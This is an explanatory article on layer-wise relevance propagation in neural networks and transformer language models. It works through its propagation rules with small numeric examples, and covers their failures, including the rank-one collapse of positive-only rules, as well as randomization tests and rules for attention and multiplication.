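# Layer-wise relevance propagation in language models: what it attributes and how it is used to compare models

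## How relevance propagation divides up a prediction (2015)

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network. It takes the output, say a score of 8 for the class "cat", and divides it among the neurons of the layer below. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons of the next layer down, and repeats this until every input has a share, called its relevance. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, where the inputs are pixels and the relevances form a heatmap over the picture. In a language model, the inputs are pieces of text, and the same procedure gives each piece a share of the model's score for the next word.

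The early heatmaps showed things a classifier's users would want to know, such as that part of the positive relevance for photographs of aeroplanes fell on blue sky. For cats, it fell on fur, but also on wood and plaster with a similar texture. It is harder to judge whether such a map is right, which depends on what the relevance values mean.

### The parts of a transformer language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it.

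A layer has two blocks. The first, the attention block, moves information between positions. For a given position, it compares a "query" vector with the "key" vectors of that position and all earlier ones. A softmax (a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1) converts the comparisons into weights, and the block adds up the positions' "value" vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Several of these computations, called attention heads, run in parallel. The second block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. Most current models use a gated MLP, which multiplies the incoming vector by two different matrices and applies a smooth nonlinear function to one of the two results (the gate). It then multiplies the two results number by number and maps the product back into the residual stream. In most models, a normalization step before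 each block rescales the vector to a standard size.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) write the logit of a token *w* as the dot product of the final vector and the unembedding column for *w*. Each column is therefore a direction, and the logit measures how far the final vector extends along it. Researchers also look for feature directions inside the model, which are directions in its activation space that stand for concepts such as a language, a topic or a grammatical number. The dot product of an activation with a feature direction indicates how strongly the concept is present.

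### What a relevance score claims

Suppose the model gives some token a logit of 12. Attribution divides that 12 among the input tokens. Sensitivity measures how much the logit would change if an input changed slightly, and the two can rank the inputs in opposite orders. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a linear model that predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. If someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the model predicts $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first investment. But the next dollar should go into the second, because the prediction is far more sensitive to it.

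In a linear model, each input contributes its value times its weight, and removing the input takes exactly that amount away from the output. In a nonlinear network the contributions interact, and one number per input cannot describe the interactions. Ancona and colleagues proposed that, for any group of inputs, an attribution method's scores should add up to the drop in output when the whole group is set to zero. None of the methods they analysed, including a variant of LRP, meets this requirement for groups of every size unless the network behaves linearly.

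A relevance score is therefore the amount of the output that traces back to a token under a stated rule for dividing values at each layer. Deleting the token would not necessarily lower the logit by that amount, and a different rule could divide the output differently. The definition of relevance does not settle whether high relevance goes with large effects, so this has to be tested for a given rule on a given network. The usual test, which Arras and colleagues trace back to the 2015 paper, is to perturb inputs in order of relevance and observe how the output changes.

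### Conservation and the basic rule

Bach and colleagues defined LRP by a conservation constraint, which requires the relevance at every layer to sum to the output $f(x)$ being explained. They did not prescribe a single formula for satisfying it.

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

Here $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron *i* in layer *l*, and layer 1 is the input. Each neuron passes its relevance back to the neurons that feed it, in portions called messages. The messages a neuron sends must add up to its relevance, which is the sum of the messages it receives.

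Conservation is a weak requirement. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) notes that assigning the entire score to the first pixel of every image would satisfy it, as would spreading the score evenly over all pixels. The 2015 paper that introduced LRP likewise warns that a division that conserves relevance need not be unique or meaningful. Any information in an LRP heatmap beyond the total comes from the propagation rule, the formula for how one kind of layer passes relevance from its outputs to its inputs.

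For an ordinary layer, neuron *j* first forms a weighted sum $z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$ of the activations $a_i$ below it, with weights $w_{ij}$ and a bias $b_j$ (a constant that the network learns), and then applies a nonlinear function to get its own activation $a_j$. The basic rule, which later papers call LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to the terms of this sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

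The nonlinear function passes relevance through unchanged. An input that supplied 30% of a neuron's sum receives 30% of the neuron's relevance, and an input that offset part of the sum receives a share of the opposite sign.

A network small enough to do by hand shows the rule at work. Its inputs are x1 = 1 and x2 = 2. It has two hidden neurons with the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to zero:

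- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) = 3
- h2 = ReLU(2·x1 − 0.5·x2) = 1
- output = h1 − h2 = 2

The output starts with relevance 2. It is the sum of +3 from h1 and −1 from h2, so h1 gets 3/2 of the relevance, or 3, and h2 gets −1/2, or −1. h1 then divides its 3 in the ratio 1 to 2, sending 1 to x1 and 2 to x2. The sum inside h2 is 2 − 1 = 1, so x1 gets 2/1 of h2's relevance of −1, or −2, and x2 gets −1/1, or +1. In total, x1 has 1 − 2 = −1 and x2 has 2 + 1 = 3. These add up to 2, as they should.

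An input's relevance can differ from the effect of setting that input to zero. Setting x2 to zero lowers the output from 2 to −1, a drop of 3, which equals the relevance of x2. Setting x1 to zero lowers h1 to 2 and switches h2 off, which leaves the output at 2 even though the relevance of x1 is −1. The negative score is correct near the actual input, where lowering x1 slightly raises the output. The output rises to 2.5 when x1 reaches 0.5, then falls as x1 decreases further because h2 is off. The scores describe the network with its present pattern of active neurons, and setting an input to zero can change that pattern.

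### The match with gradient×input, and what biases do

Gradient×input is a much simpler way to get −1 and 3. It multiplies the value of each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input, which is 1 − 2 = −1 for x1 and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for x2.

The agreement is no accident. Write $d_j$ for the derivative of the output with respect to neuron *j*, and suppose that the neuron's relevance is already $a_j d_j$. (At the top this holds trivially, since the output's relevance is its own value and its derivative with respect to itself is 1.) One step of LRP-0 then gives a neuron below

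$$R_i = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, \frac{a_j}{z_j}\, d_j$$

By the chain rule, gradient×input gives the same expression, but with the slope of the nonlinear function in place of the ratio $a_j/z_j$. For an active ReLU the ratio and the slope are both 1, and for an inactive one both count as 0. So the two methods agree at this layer and, by the same argument, at every layer down to the input. Ancona and colleagues prove the general statement, and *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) contains an earlier proof.

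On a ReLU network, LRP's basic rule gives the same result as gradient×input, so any advantage LRP has there must come from its other rules. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, point out that both methods implicitly compare the input with an all-zero input, so a value near zero gets little credit regardless of what it means. Zero is often a sensible reference for pixels, where it tends to mean empty background, but in a language model the all-zero vector would not ordinarily be the embedding of any token.

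For other nonlinear functions, the ratio and the slope differ. For tanh, the ratio is the average slope between zero and $z_j$, which is still a reasonable quantity. The sigmoid equals 0.5 at zero, so its ratio grows without limit as $z_j$ approaches zero. Ancona and colleagues found that the scores then concentrate on a few inputs and mean little. The problem is milder for SiLU, which is common in the gates of language models. At $z_j = 1$, its ratio is 0.73 and its slope is 0.93. So in a transformer, LRP and gradient×input already differ in the MLP, even before one chooses the separate rules that attention, normalization and the gate's multiplication need.

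Biases leave the match intact, provided that $z_j$ in the denominator includes the bias. What they disturb is conservation. Ordinary inputs receive only their own portion of the sum, so Bach and colleagues obtain

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right)$$

where $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the message from neuron *j* down to neuron *i*. Give h1 in the small network a bias of +1. It becomes 4 and the output becomes 3, but the scores of x1 and x2 are still −1 and 3, with a sum of 2. The bias has absorbed the missing 1. With a bias of −1 the output is 1 while the scores still sum to 2, so here the bias has injected relevance. One can spread the difference over the inputs, which restores the total at the price of crediting inputs with something that did not depend on them. Arras and colleagues turn the leak into a check on software: set every bias in the model to zero,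 and the token relevances should add up to the logit exactly.

### The epsilon rule and the positive-only rule

LRP-0 assigns excessively large relevance scores when large contributions to a neuron nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron with 1 unit of relevance has two incoming contributions, 10 and −9.9, which sum to 0.1. The rule assigns 10/0.1 = 100 units of relevance to the first input and −9.9/0.1 = −99 to the second. These scores still sum to 1, so checking that relevance is conserved doesn't reveal the problem.

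In a pure ReLU network under LRP-0, the messages are less extreme than these factors imply, because a neuron with an activation of 0.1 also has a small relevance, 0.1 times its derivative. Multiplying by 100 gives a message of 10 times the derivative, which is large but finite. The result is still fragile, because a 2% change in the second contribution, from −9.9 to −10.1, switches the neuron off and makes both messages zero. A deep network contains a great many neurons close to this threshold.

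The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the denominator, with the sign of $z_j$, to keep it away from zero:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

With ε = 0.1, the two factors fall from 100 and −99 to 50 and −49.5, so ε absorbs half of the neuron's relevance. A neuron with a sum of 10 loses only 1%. The rule thus greatly reduces the relevance passed back through neurons whose inputs mostly cancel and barely changes the rest. For ReLU networks, *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) restates the rule as gradient×input with a modified ReLU slope. The slope of an active ReLU, normally 1, shrinks when $z_j$ is small. Setting ε = 0 gives plain gradient×input, which the paper describes as noisy in deep networks.

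Researchers choose the value of ε, which sets the amount of damping. A tiny ε only prevents division by zero. Higgs and colleagues used 0.1, which they call relatively large, to get smoother scores. With a very large ε, nearly all relevance vanishes before it reaches the input. Two papers that both report "LRP-ε" may therefore have used rather different amounts of damping.

Bach and colleagues also offered a way to stabilise the division without leaking relevance into a constant. It treats positive and negative contributions separately, with a weight α on the positive ones and β on the negative ones, where α + β = 1. (Some later papers, Higgs and colleagues among them, flip the sign of β and require α − β = 1.) The version that matters most here sets α = 1 and β = 0 and so keeps only positive contributions. Without biases it reads

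$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (a_{i'} w_{i'j})^+}\, R_j$$

where the superscript + turns negative numbers into zero. No share can now exceed the relevance of the neuron it comes from. In the neuron with contributions 10 and −9.9, the first input simply takes everything.

In the small network, h1 contributed +3 to the output and h2 contributed −1, so h1 receives the whole relevance of 2 and h2 receives none, even though h2 lowered the output. The relevance of h1 is then split between its inputs in the ratio 1 to 2.

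| | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, same as gradient×input | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 0.1 | −0.81 | 2.71 | 1.90 |
| Positive-only rule | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Drop in output on setting the input to zero | 0 | 3 | |

The positive-only rule conserves relevance exactly, but it counts x1, which was evidence against the output, as evidence for it. Higgs and colleagues accept this when the aim is to find what supports a predicted class, but warn against it when opposing influences matter. A worse problem, proved in 2020, is that some rules of this kind give nearly the same heatmap in deep networks whatever the upper layers contain.

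### Deep Taylor Decomposition

None of this says why one rule should be better than another. Montavon and colleagues conceded that the choice of rule had been "mainly heuristic" and set out to derive it. They began from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point $\tilde{x}$ by its value there plus slope times distance:

$$f(x) \approx f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

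If the reference point is a root (a point where the function is zero), the first term drops out and the remaining terms divide $f(x)$ among the inputs. A good root is hard to find for a whole deep network, so Deep Taylor Decomposition expands one neuron at a time. It treats a neuron's relevance as a small function of the activations in the layer below, picks a root for that function, and passes the resulting terms down to that layer.

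Different rules correspond to different roots. A root at the origin gives LRP-0, as *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) explains. To find the root for the positive-only rule, one starts at the actual activations and shrinks only those with a positive weight until the neuron switches off. For h2 above, this lowers x1 from 1 to 0.5 and leaves x2 at 2. Only x1 has changed, so it takes all of h2's relevance. For non-negative inputs and a network with one hidden layer and no positive biases, Montavon and colleagues prove that the resulting scores conserve relevance and are never negative. Deeper networks need the further assumption, described in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), that each neuron's relevance equals its activation times a positive factor that stays roughly constant when the activations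 below it vary.

*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) showed that the method places very little constraint on the relevance scores. If the roots stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the decomposition reduces to a form of gradient×input. If the roots can move with the input, they can be chosen to produce any set of scores. The expansion is also valid only when the root lies in the same linear region as the input, where the function's slope is constant. The standard procedure does not enforce this, and in a small test network a substantial number of inputs had roots outside the region. Deep Taylor Decomposition can therefore motivate a rule that someone already wants to use, but it does not establish that the scores are correct, which has to be tested by intervening on the network.

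### Choosing what to explain

LRP explains one number, which the user chooses. For a language model, the obvious choice is the logit of the model's top-ranked token. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, use this logit for a translation model, then add up the relevance of all the neurons in each token's input vector to get one score per token.

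Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an input token that raises all the logits equally can receive a large relevance for the chosen word's logit without making that word more likely. Propagating the difference between two logits avoids this problem, because anything that contributes equally to both cancels. It also narrows the explanation to why the model favors one word over the other. Arras and colleagues use this method to study subject-verb agreement. They propagate the difference between the logits of two forms of a verb, such as "is" and "are", and measure how much of the positive relevance goes to the verb's subject. Relevance for the logit of "are" alone would also reflect everything in the sentence that makes some verb likely at that point.

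Changing the target from one logit to the difference between two can reverse the sign of an input's relevance. Suppose the small network's output is the logit of word A, and a second output, h1 − 2·h2 = 1, is the logit of word B. LRP-0 gives x1 a relevance of −1 for A and −3 for B. For the difference A − B, which equals h2 = 1, x1 gets +2 and x2 gets −1. So x1 counts against A when the target is A's logit alone, but it is the only input that favours A over B.

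Under LRP-0, subtracting the scores for B from the scores for A gives the scores for A − B. This does not hold under the positive-only rule. Propagating A − B directly gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0, while subtracting the separate scores gives 0.33 and 0.67. Explaining the difference under such a rule therefore requires computing A − B at the output and propagating that.

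## First uses on language and the first doubts (2017–2021)

LRP was first used on text in 2016, when Arras, Horn and colleagues applied it to a convolutional document classifier in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*. In 2017, in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues applied the basic rule, LRP-0, to an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a memory of earlier words. Writing out one copy of the network per word turns it into an ordinary stack of layers, so relevance can be passed back from the sentiment score to every word. Also in 2017, Ding, Liu and colleagues used LRP to visualize machine translation.

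Networks for text often multiply two computed numbers, which a rule for weighted sums does not cover. Ding and colleagues divided the relevance of a product in proportion to its factors, so the product 3 × 1 passes three quarters of its relevance to the 3 and one quarter to the 1. This conserves relevance, but the division is arbitrary, since setting either factor to zero makes the whole product zero. The rule also fails for factors such as 2 and −2, because it divides by their sum, which is zero.

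### Ranking attention heads in a translation model

A translation transformer has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation one token at a time. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) used LRP to find which encoder attention heads matter. Their encoders had six layers of eight heads. They trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French, each on 2.5 million sentence pairs from WMT, a standard collection of translated text. They trained another English–Russian model on 6 million pairs of film subtitles.

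They started from the logit of the top-ranked token and used Ding's rules to propagate its relevance back only as far as the outputs of the encoder heads. To score a head, they summed the relevances of its neurons, divided by the total for its layer, and averaged the result over every generation step in a development set. The scores can therefore be used to compare heads within a layer, but not across layers.

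In each layer, a few heads received far more relevance than the others. The LRP ranking agreed fairly well with a simpler measure, a head's "confidence", which is the average of the largest attention weight it gives to any one token. The exception was the first layer, where the most relevant head had low confidence, so the confidence measure would have missed it. This head attended to rare words. Among subtitle sentences whose rarest token was outside the 500 most common, it pointed to that token in 66% of cases and to one of the two rarest in 83%.

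The other roles came from inspecting attention weights, and LRP only helped to choose which heads to inspect. Some heads placed their largest weight on the same neighboring position at least 90% of the time. Others followed grammar. In the subtitle model, the best head for linking a verb to its subject did so in 77% of cases, compared with 45% for always guessing the most common relative position.

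The paper's best-known result came from a different method, in which Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a trainable gate and continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates. On the WMT data, this removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads with a loss of 0.15 BLEU, a score of translation quality based on overlap with a reference translation. On the subtitles, it removed 44 with a loss of 0.25. The procedure did not use relevance scores, although at least one later paper says the heads were pruned using LRP.

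Heads with a positional or syntactic role survived pruning longest, which Voita and colleagues took as support for the LRP ranking. This support is indirect, because it concerns kinds of heads rather than individual ones and the encoder's other weights kept changing while the gates closed. Functions also moved between heads; some positional heads, for example, began to track syntax. Switching off one head at a time in the original model would have tested the ranking more directly.

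### How much of a translation comes from the source

A translation model's decoder predicts each token from the source sentence and the prefix, the part of the translation it has already generated. These models sometimes "hallucinate", producing fluent sentences that have little to do with the source, and researchers had blamed this on too much reliance on the prefix. In 2020, Voita and colleagues used LRP to measure that reliance. They propagated relevance back to the source and prefix tokens and scaled the total to 1, so a source share of 0.7 leaves 0.3 for the prefix.

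Such shares only make sense as proportions if no score is negative. LRP-0, for example, could give the source 140% and the prefix −40%. The positive-only rule avoids this. Voita and colleagues applied it throughout, after using a Taylor expansion around zero to approximate attention's softmax, the normalization steps and the residual connections. They had also tried weighting positive and negative contributions equally, but judged from the heatmaps that the patterns were not reasonable. Heatmaps are weak evidence for choosing a rule, since they can look sensible without describing the model.

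The models translated English into French after training on between 1 million and 30 million sentence pairs. Each measurement was an average over 1,000 test pairs with the same source and target lengths, such as 20 source tokens and 23 target tokens. The source's share of relevance fell as the translation grew longer, and dropped sharply for the end-of-sentence token. Models trained on more data relied more on the source and concentrated their relevance on fewer tokens. During training, the source share first fell and then rose. After about 20,000 batches, the distribution of relevance over tokens was very close to its final form.

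To imitate hallucination, the experimenters gave the model a prefix from an unrelated French sentence. The source share dropped at every position, even when the prefix was only one token long. It dropped least in a model that had undergone minimum risk training, which scores whole translations that the model itself generates. Ordinary training supplies only correct prefixes, so a model is never trained to continue from a wrong one.

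The best check on the scores in this study came from word dropout, which replaces 10% of tokens with random ones during training. A model should learn to rely less on the side, source or target, whose tokens are corrupted. With false prefixes, corrupting the target side raised the source share and corrupting the source side lowered it, as expected. This supports using the scores to compare models, but showing that a source share of 0.7 is correct in absolute terms would require interventions on the tokens.

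### Partial schemes and what they left out

Many explanations of the time did not propagate relevance through the whole model. The simplest treated one layer's attention weights as relevance, ignoring the value vectors and every MLP. Attention rollout added an identity matrix to each layer's attention map to represent the residual connection, then multiplied the maps together. It still ignored the MLPs and gave the same map regardless of which output was being explained. The 2019 head-ranking method did propagate relevance, but only back to the attention heads, not to the input.

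In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) call the 2019 method "partial LRP". Their own method propagates relevance back through all the layers and records it at each attention map. It multiplies each entry's relevance by its gradient, sets negative results to zero, and averages over heads. It then adds the identity matrix to each layer's map and multiplies the maps together, as in rollout. The MLPs affect how much relevance reaches each attention map, but the final result is built only from these maps, so it cannot show what an MLP contributed. The final scores also no longer add up to the logit.

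LRP-0 can produce very large relevances at residual connections, because the two added vectors can nearly cancel, just as a neuron's inputs can. If 1,000 and −999 add up to 1 and that sum has a relevance of 1, LRP-0 gives them relevances of 1,000 and −999. Chefer and colleagues instead divide the total in proportion to absolute size, which gives each about 0.5. This keeps the scores small, but it gives −999 a positive relevance even though it lowered the sum.

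They tested the method on a vision transformer by masking pixels and recording classification accuracy, averaged over masking levels from 10% to 90%. Masking a good map's most relevant pixels first should lower accuracy quickly, while masking its least relevant pixels first should have little effect. The table gives scores for maps of the predicted class and, after the slash, of the true class.

| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
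|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.1 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 / 19.64 | 50.49 / 50.49 |
| LRP, positive-only rule | 41.94 / 41.93 | 43.49 / 43.49 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.03 / 16.04 | 54.16 / 55.04 |

For text, they fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews and compared the tokens their method scored highest with passages that people had marked as evidence. Their method matched those passages better than the other methods did at every cutoff from 10 to 80 tokens. This test measures agreement with human readers, who may rely on different words from the model.

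Full propagation with the positive-only rule did worse than raw attention on both masking tests and gave practically the same scores whichever class it was explaining. Chefer and colleagues describe the LRP variants they tested as class-agnostic in practice, meaning that the heatmaps for different objects in a picture look much alike.

### Why positive-only rules lose the upper layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, had already proved why this happens. Each step of LRP multiplies the relevance vector by a matrix. Each column shows how one neuron's relevance is divided among the neurons in the layer below. Under the positive-only rule, no entry is negative and, without biases, each column sums to 1.

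Here are three such layers with two neurons each. Relevance enters at the right, from the output, and leaves at the left, toward the input:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.3\\0.4&0.7\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.4\\0.2&0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.2\\0.5&0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.48&0.444\\0.52&0.556\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the two neurons at the top stand for "cat" and "dog". To explain "cat", we start with all the relevance on the first neuron, which selects the first column. After the rightmost matrix alone, the explanations are (0.5, 0.5) for "cat" and (0.2, 0.8) for "dog". After all three matrices, they are (0.48, 0.52) and (0.444, 0.556). The gap between their first entries has shrunk from 0.3 to 0.036, and repeating the same three layers would reduce it to about 0.001.

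The gap shrinks because each multiplication replaces the columns with weighted averages of the columns of the matrix to the left. Averages lie between the things they average, so the columns move closer together. In the limit they all point in the same direction, which makes the product a rank-one matrix. One can write it as $c\gamma^\top$, a column vector times a row vector. For any starting relevance $v$,

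$$c\gamma^\top v = (\gamma^\top v)\,c$$

and $\gamma^\top v$ is a single number. The upper layers can scale the heatmap $c$ but cannot change its pattern, and since software usually normalizes heatmaps before displaying them, even the scale disappears.

The theorem requires a sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit with no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. For non-negative columns, orthogonality means that two neurons pass their relevance to entirely separate sets of neurons, so there is nothing to average. Ordinary dense layers meet the conditions. A convolution that treats each image location separately produces convergence only within each location.

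Negative entries can prevent the collapse. For example, if a layer's matrix has the columns (2, −1) and (−1, 2), each column still sums to 1, so the layer conserves relevance, but the first entries differ by 3. After three such layers, the columns are (14, −13) and (−13, 14). The two explanations are further apart, but each now contains large scores of opposite sign.

Sixt and colleagues tested the effect on three image classifiers, a six-layer network and the much deeper VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 images for each. They replaced the relevance at the top with two random vectors, propagated both, and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. With the positive-only rule, the median similarity in the six-layer network exceeded 0.999999. In VGG-16, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture were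 almost indistinguishable.

Some rules with negative entries also converged, although the theorem does not cover them. One was the common setting that weights positive contributions by 2 and subtracts negative ones with a weight of 1. Of the methods tested, only LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input, avoided the collapse. Using LRP-0 in the dense top layers and the positive-only rule in the convolutions helped partly in VGG-16, where the top layers could then brighten or darken whole regions of the map but not change the detail within them. It did not prevent the collapse in ResNet-50.

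Such a failure is easy to overlook. Standard test images usually show one object, so a map that always highlights the object looks right. If a map looks odd, researchers can always blame the network rather than the method.

### Randomization tests and the reply to them

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. It replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the top down. If the heatmap barely changes while the network's predictions degrade badly, it cannot be explaining those predictions. Sixt and colleagues also ran this test. The methods that had collapsed toward a single direction failed it, because their maps stayed nearly the same even after some of the convolutional layers were randomized.

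Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) defended LRP, which several of them had helped to introduce, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They started from conflicting test results. On three image classifiers and 1,000 images, several LRP variants did worse than gradient methods under randomization. But when the experimenters blurred the regions that a map rated highest, the LRP maps predicted the drop in the model's output much better than the gradient maps did.

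Their first explanation concerns the score. The test usually compares heatmaps A and B with SSIM, an image-similarity measure that contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero and the test records a large change. A random number generator would therefore get an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of their good score may come from that.

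The other explanation is that a randomized network keeps much of its original behavior. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no top layer can respond to it. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues show that when two groups have the same number of activations but those in one group are ten times stronger, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of making the greater positive contribution to a neuron with random weights. In a ResNet-34, the residual connections carried so much of the signal past one randomized layer that the logits before and after were strongly correlated, so an accurate heatmap should also remain similar. Transformers have residual connections around every block, so randomizing a single block of a language model could be misleading for the same reason.

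Binder and colleagues concluded that the randomization test should be pass or fail. An explanation that does not change at all under randomization has a problem, but among those that do change, a larger change is not better. This is a good argument against ranking methods by their randomization scores, but it does not refute the rank-one proof. The cat and dog maps were computed for two different logits of the same network, without randomizing its weights. Some overlap between the maps is natural because both logits depend on the same lower layers, but the maps should not be nearly identical.

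The blurring results also don't settle the question for transformers, because they came from convolutional networks, mostly on pictures where marking the main object is enough to do well. When Chefer and colleagues tested a vision transformer by masking the most relevant pixels first, positive-only LRP scored worst of all the methods.

### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues proposed a different test in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. The test adds a constant to every input and adjusts the first layer's biases to cancel it. The network's output for each example stays the same, so one might expect the explanation to stay the same too.

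The small network from the previous section fails this test under LRP-0. It had inputs of 1 and 2, an output of 2, and relevances of −1 and 3. Subtract 1 from both inputs, making them 0 and 1, and compensate in the hidden neurons:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2) = 3
- h2 = ReLU(2·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1.5) = 1
- output = h1 − h2 = 2

The relevances are now 0 and 1.5, and the biases receive the remaining 0.5. The positive-only rule is no more stable. With the biases left out of the division, its scores also change, from 0.67 and 1.33 to 0 and 2.

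Both sets of scores are defensible because each is correct for its own reference point. LRP-0 implicitly compares the input with an all-zero input, which in the shifted network corresponds to an input of (1, 1) in the original. But the user never chose that reference point. Every propagation rule that multiplies by the raw input value has this problem, including the rules that the rank-one proof does not cover.

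### Which rules the rank-one proof reaches

The proof applies most directly to the positive-only rule, which Voita and colleagues used for every operation when computing the source and prefix shares in 2020. This rule makes all the matrices non-negative. How far their scores collapse is uncertain, because their models had only six layers on each side, residual connections slow the averaging, and the MLPs do not mix positions. Their experiments do not test for a collapse. If one occurred, a share would reflect how the network generally mixes source and prefix at that step and would depend little on the particular word predicted. The shares would still vary, since the matrices depend on the sentence and the trained weights.

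Chefer and colleagues' method also drops negative contributions as it propagates, but it multiplies the relevance at each attention map by a gradient. This gradient can be positive or negative and depends on the class, which probably explains why the resulting relevance maps distinguish between classes while those from plain LRP do not.

The proof does not cover LRP-0 or the epsilon rule, both of which keep the signs of contributions. Most later rule sets for language models use one of these two rules in their linear layers, so the strongest result against LRP does not apply to them. However, their attributions are noisy, like those of gradient×input, and the epsilon rule only reduces this noise.

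The gamma rule lies between LRP-0 and the positive-only rule. It multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance. With positive activations, contributions of 10 and −9.9 receive shares of 100 and −99 under LRP-0, but about 2 and −1 when γ = 1. Sixt and Landgraf note that the rule approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows. The theorem covers only that limit, but other rules with mixed signs also collapse, which suggests that a large γ could lose much of the information from the upper layers. A paper that uses the rule should therefore report the value of γ.

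Deep Taylor Decomposition, the theory behind the positive-only rule, did not predict these problems, and Sixt and Landgraf looked there for the cause in 2022. They showed that the theory constrains the scores very little, and proved that working layer by layer does not enlarge the region in which a reference point is valid. They also quote a 2019 overview of LRP that advises users to ask people what kind of explanation they find most understandable. Asking people is a reasonable way to design a display, but it cannot show whether the display depends on the layers that made the decision.

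Avoiding non-negative matrices may not be enough either. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes an explanation of the same insensitivity that does not depend on such matrices, and extends it to methods outside the rank-one theorem. Any new rule can be tested directly by propagating the logits of two unrelated tokens from the same sentence and comparing the two sets of scores, which takes little compute.

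## Rules for attention, normalization and gating (2022–2025)

LRP-0, the epsilon rule and the positive-only rule all divide the relevance of a weighted sum among its terms. A transformer also multiplies and divides computed quantities by one another in its attention heads, normalization steps and gated MLPs, and these operations need their own rules. The rule sets published as LRP since 2022 differ mainly in how they handle these operations.

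### Where gradient×input breaks conservation

Gradient×input is a natural starting point, because it equals LRP-0 on a ReLU network. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, used it to find the parts of a transformer that break conservation. They rewrote it as a propagation rule for a layer with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_j$:

$$R_i = x_i \sum_j \frac{R_j}{y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

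They could then take one component at a time and compare the relevance of its inputs with the relevance of its outputs.

Multiplication is the simplest case. Suppose a network multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6. The derivative with respect to the 2 is 3, so gradient×input gives the 2 a score of 2 × 3 = 6. The 3 likewise gets 6, so the scores add up to 12, twice the output. A rule that gives each factor half of the output's relevance assigns 3 to each, and the scores add up to 6.

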